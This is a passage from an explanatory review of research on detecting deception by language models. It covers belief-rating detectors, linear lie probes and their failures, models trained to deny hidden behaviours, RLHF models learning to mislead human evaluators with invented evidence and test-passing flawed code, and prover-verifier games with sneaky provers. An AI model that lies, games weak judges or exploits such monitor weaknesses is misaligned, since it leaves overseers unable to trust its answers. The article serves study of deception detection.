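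It is odd to ask whether sales advice is "factually correct", and Qwen may have meant that the advice was unethical rather than untrue. Many of the other scenarios also asked what to do, so some of the belief ratings may be partly moral judgements. The model also generated the ratings as text, and Asad and colleagues do not treat them as proof of what it believes internally.

### The experiment

The researchers tested three models with freely downloadable weights, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, under five sets of instructions.

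| Instructions | Answer requested | Delivery requested |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Whatever the model's reasoning leads to | None specified |
| Persuasive | The answer it believes correct | Confident and authoritative |
| Plain falsehood | An incorrect answer | Plain |
| Credible falsehood | An incorrect answer | Honest-seeming |
| Inflated falsehood | An incorrect answer | Honest-seeming, with maximum certainty |

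The questions came from three datasets. ThoughtCrime supplied 100 choices between an ethical and an unethical action, DeceptionBench 300 scenarios with conflicting motives, and MASK 334 items that pressure a model to lie or spread disinformation.

GPT-5 Nano then labelled each response as deceptive or not. It was given the reasoning trace, the answer and a reference answer, but not the two ratings. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators, but less well with those of three other judge models (kappa between 0.39 and 0.63). The detection scores below measure how well the ratings predict GPT-5 Nano's labels, including the incorrect ones.

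On ThoughtCrime, the models almost never deceived unless the instructions asked for a false answer. On the other two datasets, GPT-5 Nano labelled between 8 and 57 per cent of the neutral responses deceptive, depending on the model. The paper calls this "emergent" deception because the added instructions did not request a falsehood. But the scenario sometimes requested one, as in the counterfeit case, so not all of the deception was unprompted.

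When the instructions asked for a falsehood, average belief in the deceptive answers was only about 0.05 to 0.12. Commitment was higher and easier to change. On ThoughtCrime, Qwen's average commitment rose from 0.44 with the credible falsehood instructions to 0.85 with the inflated ones, while its belief stayed below 0.08. Some of that rise occurred because the model was following the inflated instructions, which told it to report the highest confidence it could justify, but those instructions did not raise its belief rating.

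### Which deceptive answers readers preferred

A high commitment rating matters if it goes with text that people find convincing. Asad and colleagues showed students two deceptive answers to the same prompt, with the ratings hidden, and asked which was more likely to influence their own thinking. The students chose the answer with the higher commitment rating in 37 of 47 comparisons, which the paper reports as 78 per cent. The count leaves out four comparisons in which they found the answers equally convincing.

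This does not show that commitment itself persuaded them, because the answers in each pair could also have differed in content and style. One came from the ordinary Qwen model and the other from a version the researchers had trained on nearly 22,000 unethical choices. The result fits the earlier evidence that surer wording raises readers' confidence, but it is weaker than evidence from an experiment that changes only the wording.

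The extra training also raised Qwen's commitment by about 0.10 on DeceptionBench and MASK with neutral instructions, while average belief barely changed. A model can therefore become more assertive without a matching rise in its estimate that it is right.

### Why low belief works better than the gap

Low belief alone was a better warning sign than the gap, even though the gap is large when a model firmly defends something it rates as false. Qwen's average ratings on DeceptionBench, with neutral instructions, show why.

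| Qwen's answers | Commitment | Belief | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not deceptive | 0.736 | 0.808 | −0.072 |
| Deceptive | 0.559 | 0.348 | +0.210 |
| Difference | −0.177 | −0.460 | +0.282 |

Belief was 0.46 lower for deceptive answers, but commitment was also lower, by about 0.18. Subtracting one from the other therefore reduces the difference to 0.28. It also adds any random variation in the commitment rating.

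The next table gives the AUROC for each warning sign when the instructions did not request a falsehood. According to the paper, these scores cover both the neutral and persuasive instructions, but the number of responses matches the neutral instructions alone.

| Model and dataset | Low belief | Large gap | Low commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.884 | 0.756 | 0.732 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.864 | 0.823 | 0.723 |
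| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.716 | 0.705 | 0.558 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.825 | 0.819 | 0.649 |
| GPT-OSS, DeceptionBench | 0.600 | 0.476 | 0.504 |
| GPT-OSS, MASK | 0.677 | 0.653 | 0.543 |

Low belief did best in every row, though for GLM its lead over the gap is too small to mean much. The GPT-OSS figures are rough because each is based on fewer than 30 deceptive answers.

The top score for unrequested deception is 0.89 in the paper's abstract and 0.884 in its detailed results. If the ratings for deceptive answers and for other answers followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that score could catch 80 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging about 20 per cent of the others. A developer could use such a detector to decide which answers to examine first, but it would raise too many false alarms for automatic blocking.

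The abstract reports an AUROC of up to 0.99 for instructed deception. This figure comes from ThoughtCrime and combines responses to all five sets of instructions. GPT-OSS, which had the highest score, deceived in nearly every response when instructed to state a falsehood and in none otherwise. A detector could therefore have scored about 0.99 just by identifying which instructions the model had received.

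Asad and colleagues tested whether the low belief ratings merely reflected those instructions. They showed each model its earlier answer in a new conversation, without the instructions, and asked for the rating again. The instructions alone did not explain the low ratings. On ThoughtCrime, Qwen and GPT-OSS still rated their deceptive answers at about 0.05. On the other datasets, their ratings of requested falsehoods mostly rose but stayed below 0.25. For deception under neutral instructions, Qwen and GLM gave average ratings of 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for answers that were not deceptive.

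Models do not always give their ratings in a usable form. On DeceptionBench with neutral instructions, GPT-OSS gave a readable commitment rating in only 136 of 289 labelled responses. A developer would have to decide how to treat the rest.

### Errors the model believes

A model's confidence gives no warning when the model rates a wrong answer as likely to be correct. If Gemma accepted its own mistaken account of the randomNum function, for example, it would have given that account a high rating. Some trained models also report high confidence in their false answers.

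The tests do not penalise the method for missing such errors. GPT-5 Nano was instructed to label ordinary mistakes as not deceptive, so a detector scores better when it does not flag an honest mistake. An AUROC of 0.88 for deception is weak evidence of how many wrong answers the same ratings would catch.

A model can also have low confidence in its answer because it is uncertain. For example, a model that guesses an obscure date may give its guess a confidence of 0.15 without trying to mislead anyone. The warning is still useful to the user, but it doesn't show that the model is lying.

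The belief question also covers only the model's answer, and a model can give a correct answer with a false explanation. When Claude correctly added 36 and 59 but wrongly described how it did so, an accurate rating of its belief in the answer would have been high. Asking about belief can therefore detect some deceptive explanations, but not misleading explanations in general.

Asad and colleagues did not test models trained to manipulate their own ratings. A model that deceives to achieve a goal could give a false rating for the same reason. Asking a model directly whether it lied can also produce unhelpful answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) examined models that give untruthful answers on censored subjects. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, said it had been deceptive more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Detectors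 that read the model's internal state worked well in that study and needed little computation.

### How a linear probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe is a small classifier that turns those numbers into a score. If the activations are h₁ to hₙ, the probe calculates

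score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + k))

where the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant k come from training. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a higher one means that the activations look more like the deceptive examples.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common way to train one:

1. Take a few hundred simple statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
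2. Feed each statement to the model as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.
3. Record the activations from one layer, leaving out the last five tokens. The text then stops at "The blue whale is the", before the words show whether the statement is true.
4. Fit the weights so that the score is high after the deceptive instruction and low after the honest one.

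To check a new response, a developer averages the result over its tokens and flags the response if the average is above a threshold. Unlike the belief question, this requires access to the activations, which people who use a commercial model through a website do not have.

The probes' training labels record which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested such probes on inserted responses that stated no value and so could not be lies. The probes still separated the honest instruction from the deceptive one, so a high score can mean that the probe has detected the instruction rather than a lie.

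A probe may also learn the format of its examples. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject, such as history, perfectly detected lies about geography and science. But all the lies shared a template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned that instead of anything about deception.

### From instructed lies to other kinds

Natarajan and colleagues tested their general probe, trained on Gemma 2 9B, on ten sets of more realistic responses. When the instructions were to convince someone of a falsehood, the AUROC was 0.984. When a scenario pressured the model to lie about facts it had learned, the AUROC fell to 0.374. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

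In one example, the model had to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about the 737 MAX software problems before the crashes, and the model answered truthfully. The general probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may have reacted to the model departing from its role. The same probe often flagged fiction, which is not deceptive either.

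They also trained probes with instructions about particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The pressure probe raised the score on the known-facts test from 0.374 to 0.697. Across all ten datasets, the general probe averaged 0.689 and the best specialised probe for each dataset averaged 0.797. The second average is inflated because the researchers picked each probe after seeing its score on that dataset.

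Liars' Bench, a collection of tests that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, covers lies with different motives and subjects. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) used four of these tests on Mistral Small 3.1 in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. The table compares a general probe with one trained on examples from the same test.

| What the model does when it lies | General probe (AUROC) | Probe trained on the same test (AUROC) |
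|---|---|---|
| Follows an instruction to convince the user of a falsehood about itself | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender, a secret it learned in training | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Picks an answer it had shown it considered wrong, in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The activations evidently contain information about each kind of lie, but the general probe does not detect it. On the last test, the probe ranked the answers almost backwards. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.87, but a developer would have to know in advance which kind of lie to expect. The general and same-test probes are not strictly comparable, because the same-test probes read activations from a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive. Some of the labels in the two harm-related tests may also be wrong.

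Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found much better transfer in Llama 3.1 70B. A probe trained on instructed lies detected lies that the scenario encouraged but did not request with an AUROC of 0.918. A probe trained on the unrequested lies detected instructed lies with an AUROC of 0.999. The shared format may be one reason, since both sets gave the model a scenario and a fact and then asked about that fact. The tests in Liars' Bench differ much more from one another.

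Luikham's probes were less accurate at identifying the kind of lie. Those trained on instructed lies correctly labelled almost all the honest answers, but only 16 per cent of unrequested fabrications and 39 per cent of unrequested omissions.

Models also lie at different rates and in different ways when nobody tells them to. In one setting in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9 per cent of cases when lying was merely useful and in 88 per cent when it was instructed to lie. The instructed lies more often involved omission and made-up policies. The instructions included worked examples of deception, which may partly explain their variety, but a detector trained only on such lies could learn patterns that are rare in lies told without instruction.

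### Checking that the model lied

Testing a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples. A model told to play a dishonest salesperson may only be following a script. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so an apparent lie may be sincere. Training may also make a model give a false answer reflexively, without planning to mislead anyone.

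Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to reduce this doubt. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it, and kept only responses whose reasoning traces showed that the model recognised the truth. One version used feminine word forms when it translated a user's sentence into French, and it wrote in its trace that the user was female. When the user asked directly, it replied that it had no information about their gender.

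The researchers compared these trained lies with lies that ordinary models told when instructed to. One probe was trained on honest and deceptive instructions, as described above, and the other read the activations as the model answered a question such as "did you lie?" Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

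| Probe | Balanced accuracy: instructed lies | Balanced accuracy: trained lies | AUROC: instructed lies | AUROC: trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

On the trained lies, the first probe's decisions were barely better than guessing. Its AUROC was still 0.75, the same as the other probe's, so it could partly separate lies from honest answers, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues had set each threshold so that the probe would flag 1 per cent of ordinary answers. A developer could choose a better threshold with labelled examples of the model's lies, but someone looking for unknown lies would not have such examples.

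A judge model that read the reasoning traces did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage in this test because the researchers had kept only lies that were evident from the traces.

An influential 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses while flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a fault in the code that set the threshold. With the fault corrected, the probe caught 73.2 per cent.

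Detection of instructed lies improved with model capability across 31 models, but the researchers did not test whether the same holds for trained lies. A better lie detector would not help with sincere mistakes, because there is no lie to detect when the model accepts its own error. One probe for lying failed on errors that a model had learned from human approval.

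## Scoring explanations by whether they expose errors

Another approach measures whether an explanation helps a reader tell a right answer from a wrong one, without considering the model's knowledge. A widely cited experiment suggests that ordinary training could make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard stage in training a chatbot. Developers first build a reward model that imitates people's ratings of answers, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people give high ratings to answers that only look right, training can reward those answers too.

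In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a small DeepSeek model wrote code to solve a problem. The reward for reading came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

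Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience then judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted: before | After | All judgements that were wrong: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
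| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose by up to 24.1 percentage points on reading and by 18.3 on programming, while the models hardly improved at the tasks. On reading, the evaluators' overall error rate also rose, and in the first row it ended up worse than guessing. Greater leniency alone would not explain this rise, because about half of the answers were right, so accepting more answers in general would have gained roughly as many correct judgements as it lost.

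Before training, the reading model sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent. Even so, the evaluator caught the error only in the untrained model's program.

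Wen and colleagues also tried a probe similar to one that had detected sabotaged code, with an AUROC of 0.993, in a model that had learned to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in its prompt. On the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than guessing, even after the researchers made it more flexible and searched for the best settings. The earlier model had learned one specific behaviour, whereas the RLHF-trained model may have had no internal sign that its program was wrong.

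### A flaw in the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading model could rarely have learned to answer correctly. The code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

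Researchers reran the reading experiment with the general reward model and reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy did not. They then supplied the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but perhaps not all of the original pattern.

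The critique, published on the ICLR Blogposts site, did not repeat the human evaluation, so it does not show whether people would find the corrected model's wrong answers less convincing. It also does little to undermine the programming result. The code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if this caused most of the effect.

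A longer version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also say that many developers shorten inputs to save computing power. But their paper did not mention either choice and described the setup as standard practice.

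The human results still show that training a model to win the approval of a judge who cannot check its answers can make its errors much harder to catch, but they are weak evidence about how often normal training does this. In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead, and acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less.

### A score for error verifiability

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, proposed a score for error verifiability, meaning how well an explanation lets a reader tell whether the answer is correct. The score concerns the answer being explained, unlike simulatability, which concerns the model's answers to other questions.

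A rater, who may be a person or a language model, first judges the answer without the explanation. This judgement sorts the answers into four cells:

| | Rater accepted it without the explanation | Rater rejected it without the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Answer is wrong | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

A rater then judges the answer with the explanation. Each cell's score, v, is the share of its answers that the rater now judges correctly, and the balanced score is the mean of the four:

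balanced score = ¼ (v_TP + v_FN + v_FP + v_TN)

The false-negative and false-positive cells show whether explanations correct a mistaken first judgement, and the true-positive and true-negative cells show whether they preserve a correct one.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right. The table compares a rater who accepts every answer after reading the explanations with a more selective rater. The numbers are invented.

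| Cell | Answers | Accepts everything: judged correctly | Selective rater: judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 800 | 100% | 95% |
| FN | 100 | 100% | 60% |
| FP | 40 | 0% | 30% |
| TN | 60 | 0% | 80% |
| Ordinary accuracy | | 90% | 88% |
| Balanced score | | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Accepting everything gives the higher ordinary accuracy because the model is usually right. But the balanced score is ¼ (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 0.5, whether the model is right half the time or 99 per cent of the time.

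The formula can also be written with acceptance rates. Let H be the average acceptance rate in the two cells of right answers, and F the average in the two cells of wrong ones. Then

balanced score = ½ + ½ (H − F)

A rater who ignores correctness has H = F and scores 0.5, whether they accept everything, reject everything or toss a coin. An explanation that changes no judgements also scores 0.5, because the TP and TN cells then score 1 and the other two score 0.

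The score is undefined if the rater also accepts every answer when shown no explanations, because the FN and TN cells are then empty. A score above 0.5 also does not prove that the explanation helped. Someone who ignores explanations, judges each answer afresh and is right 70 per cent of the time could score about 0.7.

### The human study

Zhu and colleagues compared three small commercial models, acting as raters, with 19 university students who had passed a test of mathematics and English. The study used 40 solutions to competition mathematics problems, ten from each cell. Each student judged eight answers alone and eight with explanations, and never saw the same problem twice. Students had up to four minutes per answer, could not use paper or a calculator, and earned more for being accurate.

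The students made 152 judgements in each condition, of which 127 (83.6 per cent) were correct without explanations and 123 (80.9 per cent) with them. That difference could easily be chance, so the study does not show that explanations harmed the students, but it does suggest that they added little for people who could already check the answers themselves.

The models behaved differently. When they had to reply immediately, explanations raised their accuracy from 55.0 to 84.8 per cent. They reached 85.0 per cent without explanations when they could reason first.

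Zhu and colleagues treat the models as reasonable substitutes for people because Cohen's kappa between them was about 0.5 in the settings they adopted. But two raters who are usually right will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. If a model is right with probability p and a student with probability q, and their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Half of the answers in this study were right. If both raters also accept about half, kappa is twice the probability of agreement minus 1. For models that reply immediately with an explanation, p is 0.848 and q is 0.809, so the probability of agreement would be 0.715 and kappa would be 0.43.

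| Setting | Models' accuracy | Students' accuracy | Measured kappa | Kappa if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, immediate reply | 55.0% | 83.6% | 0.065 | about 0.07 |
| Answer only, reasoning first | 85.0% | 83.6% | 0.481 | about 0.47 |
| With explanation, immediate reply | 84.8% | 80.9% | 0.501 | about 0.43 |
| With explanation, reasoning first | 90.8% | 80.9% | 0.488 | about 0.50 |

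The measured values are close to what accuracy alone would produce. The study therefore offers little evidence that the same explanations mislead models and people, which would have to be true for models to replace human raters.

In their main experiments, the researchers let the models reason before judging the answer without the explanation, but had the models reply immediately when shown the explanation. The results below describe how explanations affect these models and may not apply to people.

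### Training stages

The researchers scored two small models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, at successive stages of training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate good answers, and preference optimization teaches it to favour answers that raters prefer. These are Tulu's results on school mathematics problems. The rejection and acceptance rates are averages of the two relevant cells, and d′ and c are calculated from them.

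| Stage | Model's accuracy | Balanced score | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.4% | 0.737 | 80% | 67% | 1.3 | +0.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65.9% | 0.854 | 79% | 91% | 2.2 | −0.3 |
| Preference optimization | 82.2% | 0.823 | 71% | 93% | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Final model | 88.2% | 0.839 | 74% | 94% | 2.2 | −0.4 |

Zhu and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they conclude that training greatly improves accuracy but leaves verifiability flat or worse. For both models, the final version scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher on verifiability than the base version on all four sets of questions they report. Most of the gain usually came with supervised fine-tuning. After that, the score fell slightly on the school problems but rose a little on the other three sets.

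The researchers worry about the decline on wrong answers. On the school problems, preference optimization lowered Tulu's FP score from 0.717 to 0.602, so raters caught fewer of the errors that were hard to spot without an explanation. The researchers suggest that more fluent writing hid the clues. This is plausible, but the model was also making fewer mistakes by then, and the ones that remained may have been on harder questions. Testing whether fluency was the cause would require comparing explanations of the same wrong answers from before and after preference optimization.

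### Stronger models

The researchers also compared seven finished models and found that the more accurate ones tended to score lower. The table shows results for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced score | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 56.3% | 0.654 | 66% | 65% | 0.8 | 0.0 |
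| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.4% | 0.629 | 49% | 77% | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.648 | 58% | 72% | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.2% | 0.639 | 50% | 78% | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Grok 4 | 71.6% | 0.539 | 14% | 94% | 0.5 | −1.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.1% | 0.590 | 26% | 92% | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 0.563 | 16% | 96% | 0.8 | −1.4 |

Raters rejected 66 per cent of OLMo's wrong answers but only 16 per cent of DeepSeek's, yet d′ was about the same for both models. The raters were much more willing to accept DeepSeek's answers, right or wrong, as judge models often are when they see a plausible explanation. The balanced score still falls because it depends on the difference between two acceptance rates, which shrinks as both approach 100 per cent. Only Grok 4 had a clearly lower d′.

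The result therefore shows that raters applied a laxer standard to strong models' explanations, not that those explanations contain less information about whether the answer is right. The laxer standard is still dangerous for anyone relying on the rater to catch errors.

The lowest scores in mathematics are less informative. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 answered at least 98 per cent of the competition problems correctly and scored 0.516 and 0.567. The researchers sampled 200 questions, so half of each score depends on the equivalent of only three or four wrong answers, some of which may be mistakes in the answer key. Llama 4 Maverick, which answered 90.3 per cent of the problems correctly, scored highest on them, at 0.833.

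The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of model size. The paper groups Qwen3 with the frontier models, but the version it tested has 8 billion parameters, about as many as the three small models.

### Rewriting explanations to reveal errors

Zhu and colleagues developed two methods that rewrite an explanation without changing the answer. For mathematics they used reflect-and-rephrase:

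1. Collect several other responses to the same question.
2. Have a model compare them with the original. It looks for different final answers, conflicting steps and assumptions that might be wrong, and estimates whether the original is correct.
3. Have the model rewrite the original explanation so that doubtful steps look doubtful. It keeps the final answer and does not mention the other responses.

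If the original gives a tank's capacity as 40 litres and most of the others give 60, the rewritten text might present the step that led to 40 as uncertain, so that a reader would know which step to check.

The factual method, called oracle-rephrase, uses an external fact-checker:

1. A model lists every claim in the explanation that someone could check.
2. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labels each claim correct, incorrect or not verifiable, and gives a reason.
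3. The first model rewrites the explanation with a visible note beside each claim labelled incorrect or not verifiable.

The table shows changes in the balanced score for explanations by three small models. Tulu did the rewriting throughout.

| Method and questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect-and-rephrase, competition mathematics | +0.040 | +0.024 | +0.061 |
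| Reflect-and-rephrase, school mathematics | +0.027 | +0.048 | +0.083 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase, TruthfulQA | +0.007 | −0.069 | −0.027 |
| Oracle-rephrase, MMLU | +0.086 | +0.066 | +0.045 |
| Oracle-rephrase, TruthfulQA | +0.069 | +0.038 | +0.026 |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. Comparing responses didn't help on these questions, probably because the responses often share the same misconception. In mathematics, a wrong calculation is more likely to conflict with another attempt, but comparing attempts would still miss an error that a model makes every time.

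The gains are modest even with a strong fact-checker. Of Llama's wrong MMLU answers that had fooled raters without an explanation, raters caught 29 per cent with the original explanation and 51 per cent with the annotated one. Raters may have accepted some of the rest because the fact-checker missed the error, the rewriting dropped the note or they ignored it.

Another objection to using an oracle is practical, since a developer who can have a stronger model check every claim could have that model answer the question instead. Annotation is more useful when a reader needs to see which claims are doubtful, or when the checker can look up facts but can't solve the whole problem. The researchers tested the rewritten explanations only on models, so it is unknown how much they would help people.

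### Why restyling and hedging did not help

The researchers tried three rewrites that changed only the style. One split the reasoning into numbered steps, another made the language more formal and precise, and the third removed repetition and filler. On the school problems, each rewrite lowered the balanced score for all three models, by 0.015 to 0.080. On competition problems, the effects were small and mixed.

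A new layout gives the rater no new facts for checking the answer, and the rewriting may have removed useful clues. An awkward or inconsistent passage can be a sign of a mistake, and an editor who tidies it up without noticing the mistake makes it harder to find. When Llama's wrong answers to school problems had fooled raters without an explanation, the raters caught 56 per cent of them with the original explanations but only 37 or 38 per cent with the restyled ones.

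To test hedging, the researchers ranked each model's responses by the model's confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure. They measured confidence in three ways: the probabilities of the words in the response, a score the model stated, and the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was correct. They varied the share of rewritten responses from none to all.

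The confidence measures did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to show which responses to hedge. If they had, hedging only the low-confidence responses should have given the best result. In most cases the best result came from hedging all the responses or none, and the improvement was usually below 0.02.

Steyvers and colleagues found that matching the wording to the model's confidence helped human readers, but their models had fairly informative probabilities. Hedging may therefore work when the model's confidence is informative and readers take notice of it. Neither condition clearly held for these small models and their automated raters.

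Choosing among several responses did not reliably help either. For Llama on competition mathematics, picking the response the model rated most likely to be true raised accuracy by 4 points but lowered the balanced score by 0.050.

### The apparent conflict with interactive displays

The interactive displays that Zhou and colleagues tested helped students locate errors, though the displays added no facts. Differences between the experiments could explain why this result seems to contradict the one for restyling.

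A clearer layout can help a person keep track of a number from one paragraph to the next, but it helps a language model less because the model processes the whole text regardless of layout.

The errors also differed. The students could probably recognize a planted mistake once they looked at the right step, but Zhu and colleagues used mistakes that models had made on their own, including false statements about academic subjects. A reader who does not know the correct date cannot tell that a stated date is wrong, however the explanation is laid out.

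Both results can therefore be right. A better display can help people find errors they are able to recognize, but only new information will help with errors they can't. Neither study showed people the restyled explanations, which would test this directly.

### Prover-verifier games

Instead of rewriting explanations after the model has answered, researchers have also tried to train models to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024).

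In a first experiment, training a model only to get the right answer raised its accuracy, but its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds per solution got worse at judging whether the solutions were correct.

The researchers then set up a game with a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover had two roles. As a helpful prover, it had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and as a sneaky prover, it had to write wrong ones that the verifier would accept. Each round went as follows:

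1. Train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. Train the prover in both roles, with a reward that depends on the verifier's score and on whether the solution's correctness suits the role.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training material, and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

The aim is a verifier that is complete and sound. It gives each solution z to problem x a score v(x, z) from 0 to 1. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and always score 1. Soundness means that every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind scores 0.

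Kirchner and colleagues proved that an idealized version of the game reaches a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold. In that version, the verifier commits to a way of scoring and the provers make their best response. If any wrong solution could earn a positive score, the sneaky prover would gain by using it, so the outcome would not be stable. Real models can't search every possible solution, so the theorem describes the goal of training but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it.

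One sneaky solution calculated how much two people would each pay to paint 1,150 square feet when a 50-dollar gallon covers 400. It gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, rounded up to 4 gallons, and split the 200-dollar cost into 100 dollars each. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need only 3 gallons and should pay 75 dollars each. The later steps follow correctly from the wrong quotient, which makes the mistake easy to miss in 45 seconds.

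In the main human study, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgements of right and wrong solutions. As training progressed, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the prover solved more problems than the model had before training, and its solutions were about as easy to check. Training for correctness alone, by contrast, made solutions less clear.

The paper also reports that people found the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds. The finding comes from a pilot study with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month. The researchers acknowledge that practice or fatigue could have affected the result.

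Unlike the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, the game trains the verifier on known answers and on examples of the tricks used against it. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was right. People's accuracy did not significantly improve, though this result comes from the same flawed pilot.

A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The method requires problems with known answers, and the researchers did not test whether clarity learned on mathematics carries over to subjects such as medicine.

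### Separating the solver from the explainer

Training the prover to write checkable solutions made it less accurate. The helpful prover got about 60 per cent of the problems right, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding it by having one model solve the problem and another turn the solution into a clear proof.

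Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for correctness, then left it unchanged. A translator rewrote each solution so that a small verifier could check it, while a sneaky version of the translator wrote solutions meant to make the verifier accept wrong answers. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

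| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so it lost almost none of the accuracy. The ordinary game may have done badly for another reason, since its prover could not reason privately before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge this and propose testing it.

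A translator is called "faithful" if it gives the same answer as the solver. This is a much weaker requirement than correctly reporting what determined the answer. The translator could replace the solver's reasoning with a different argument for the same answer, so a reader might be able to check the answer and still be misled about how the solver found it.

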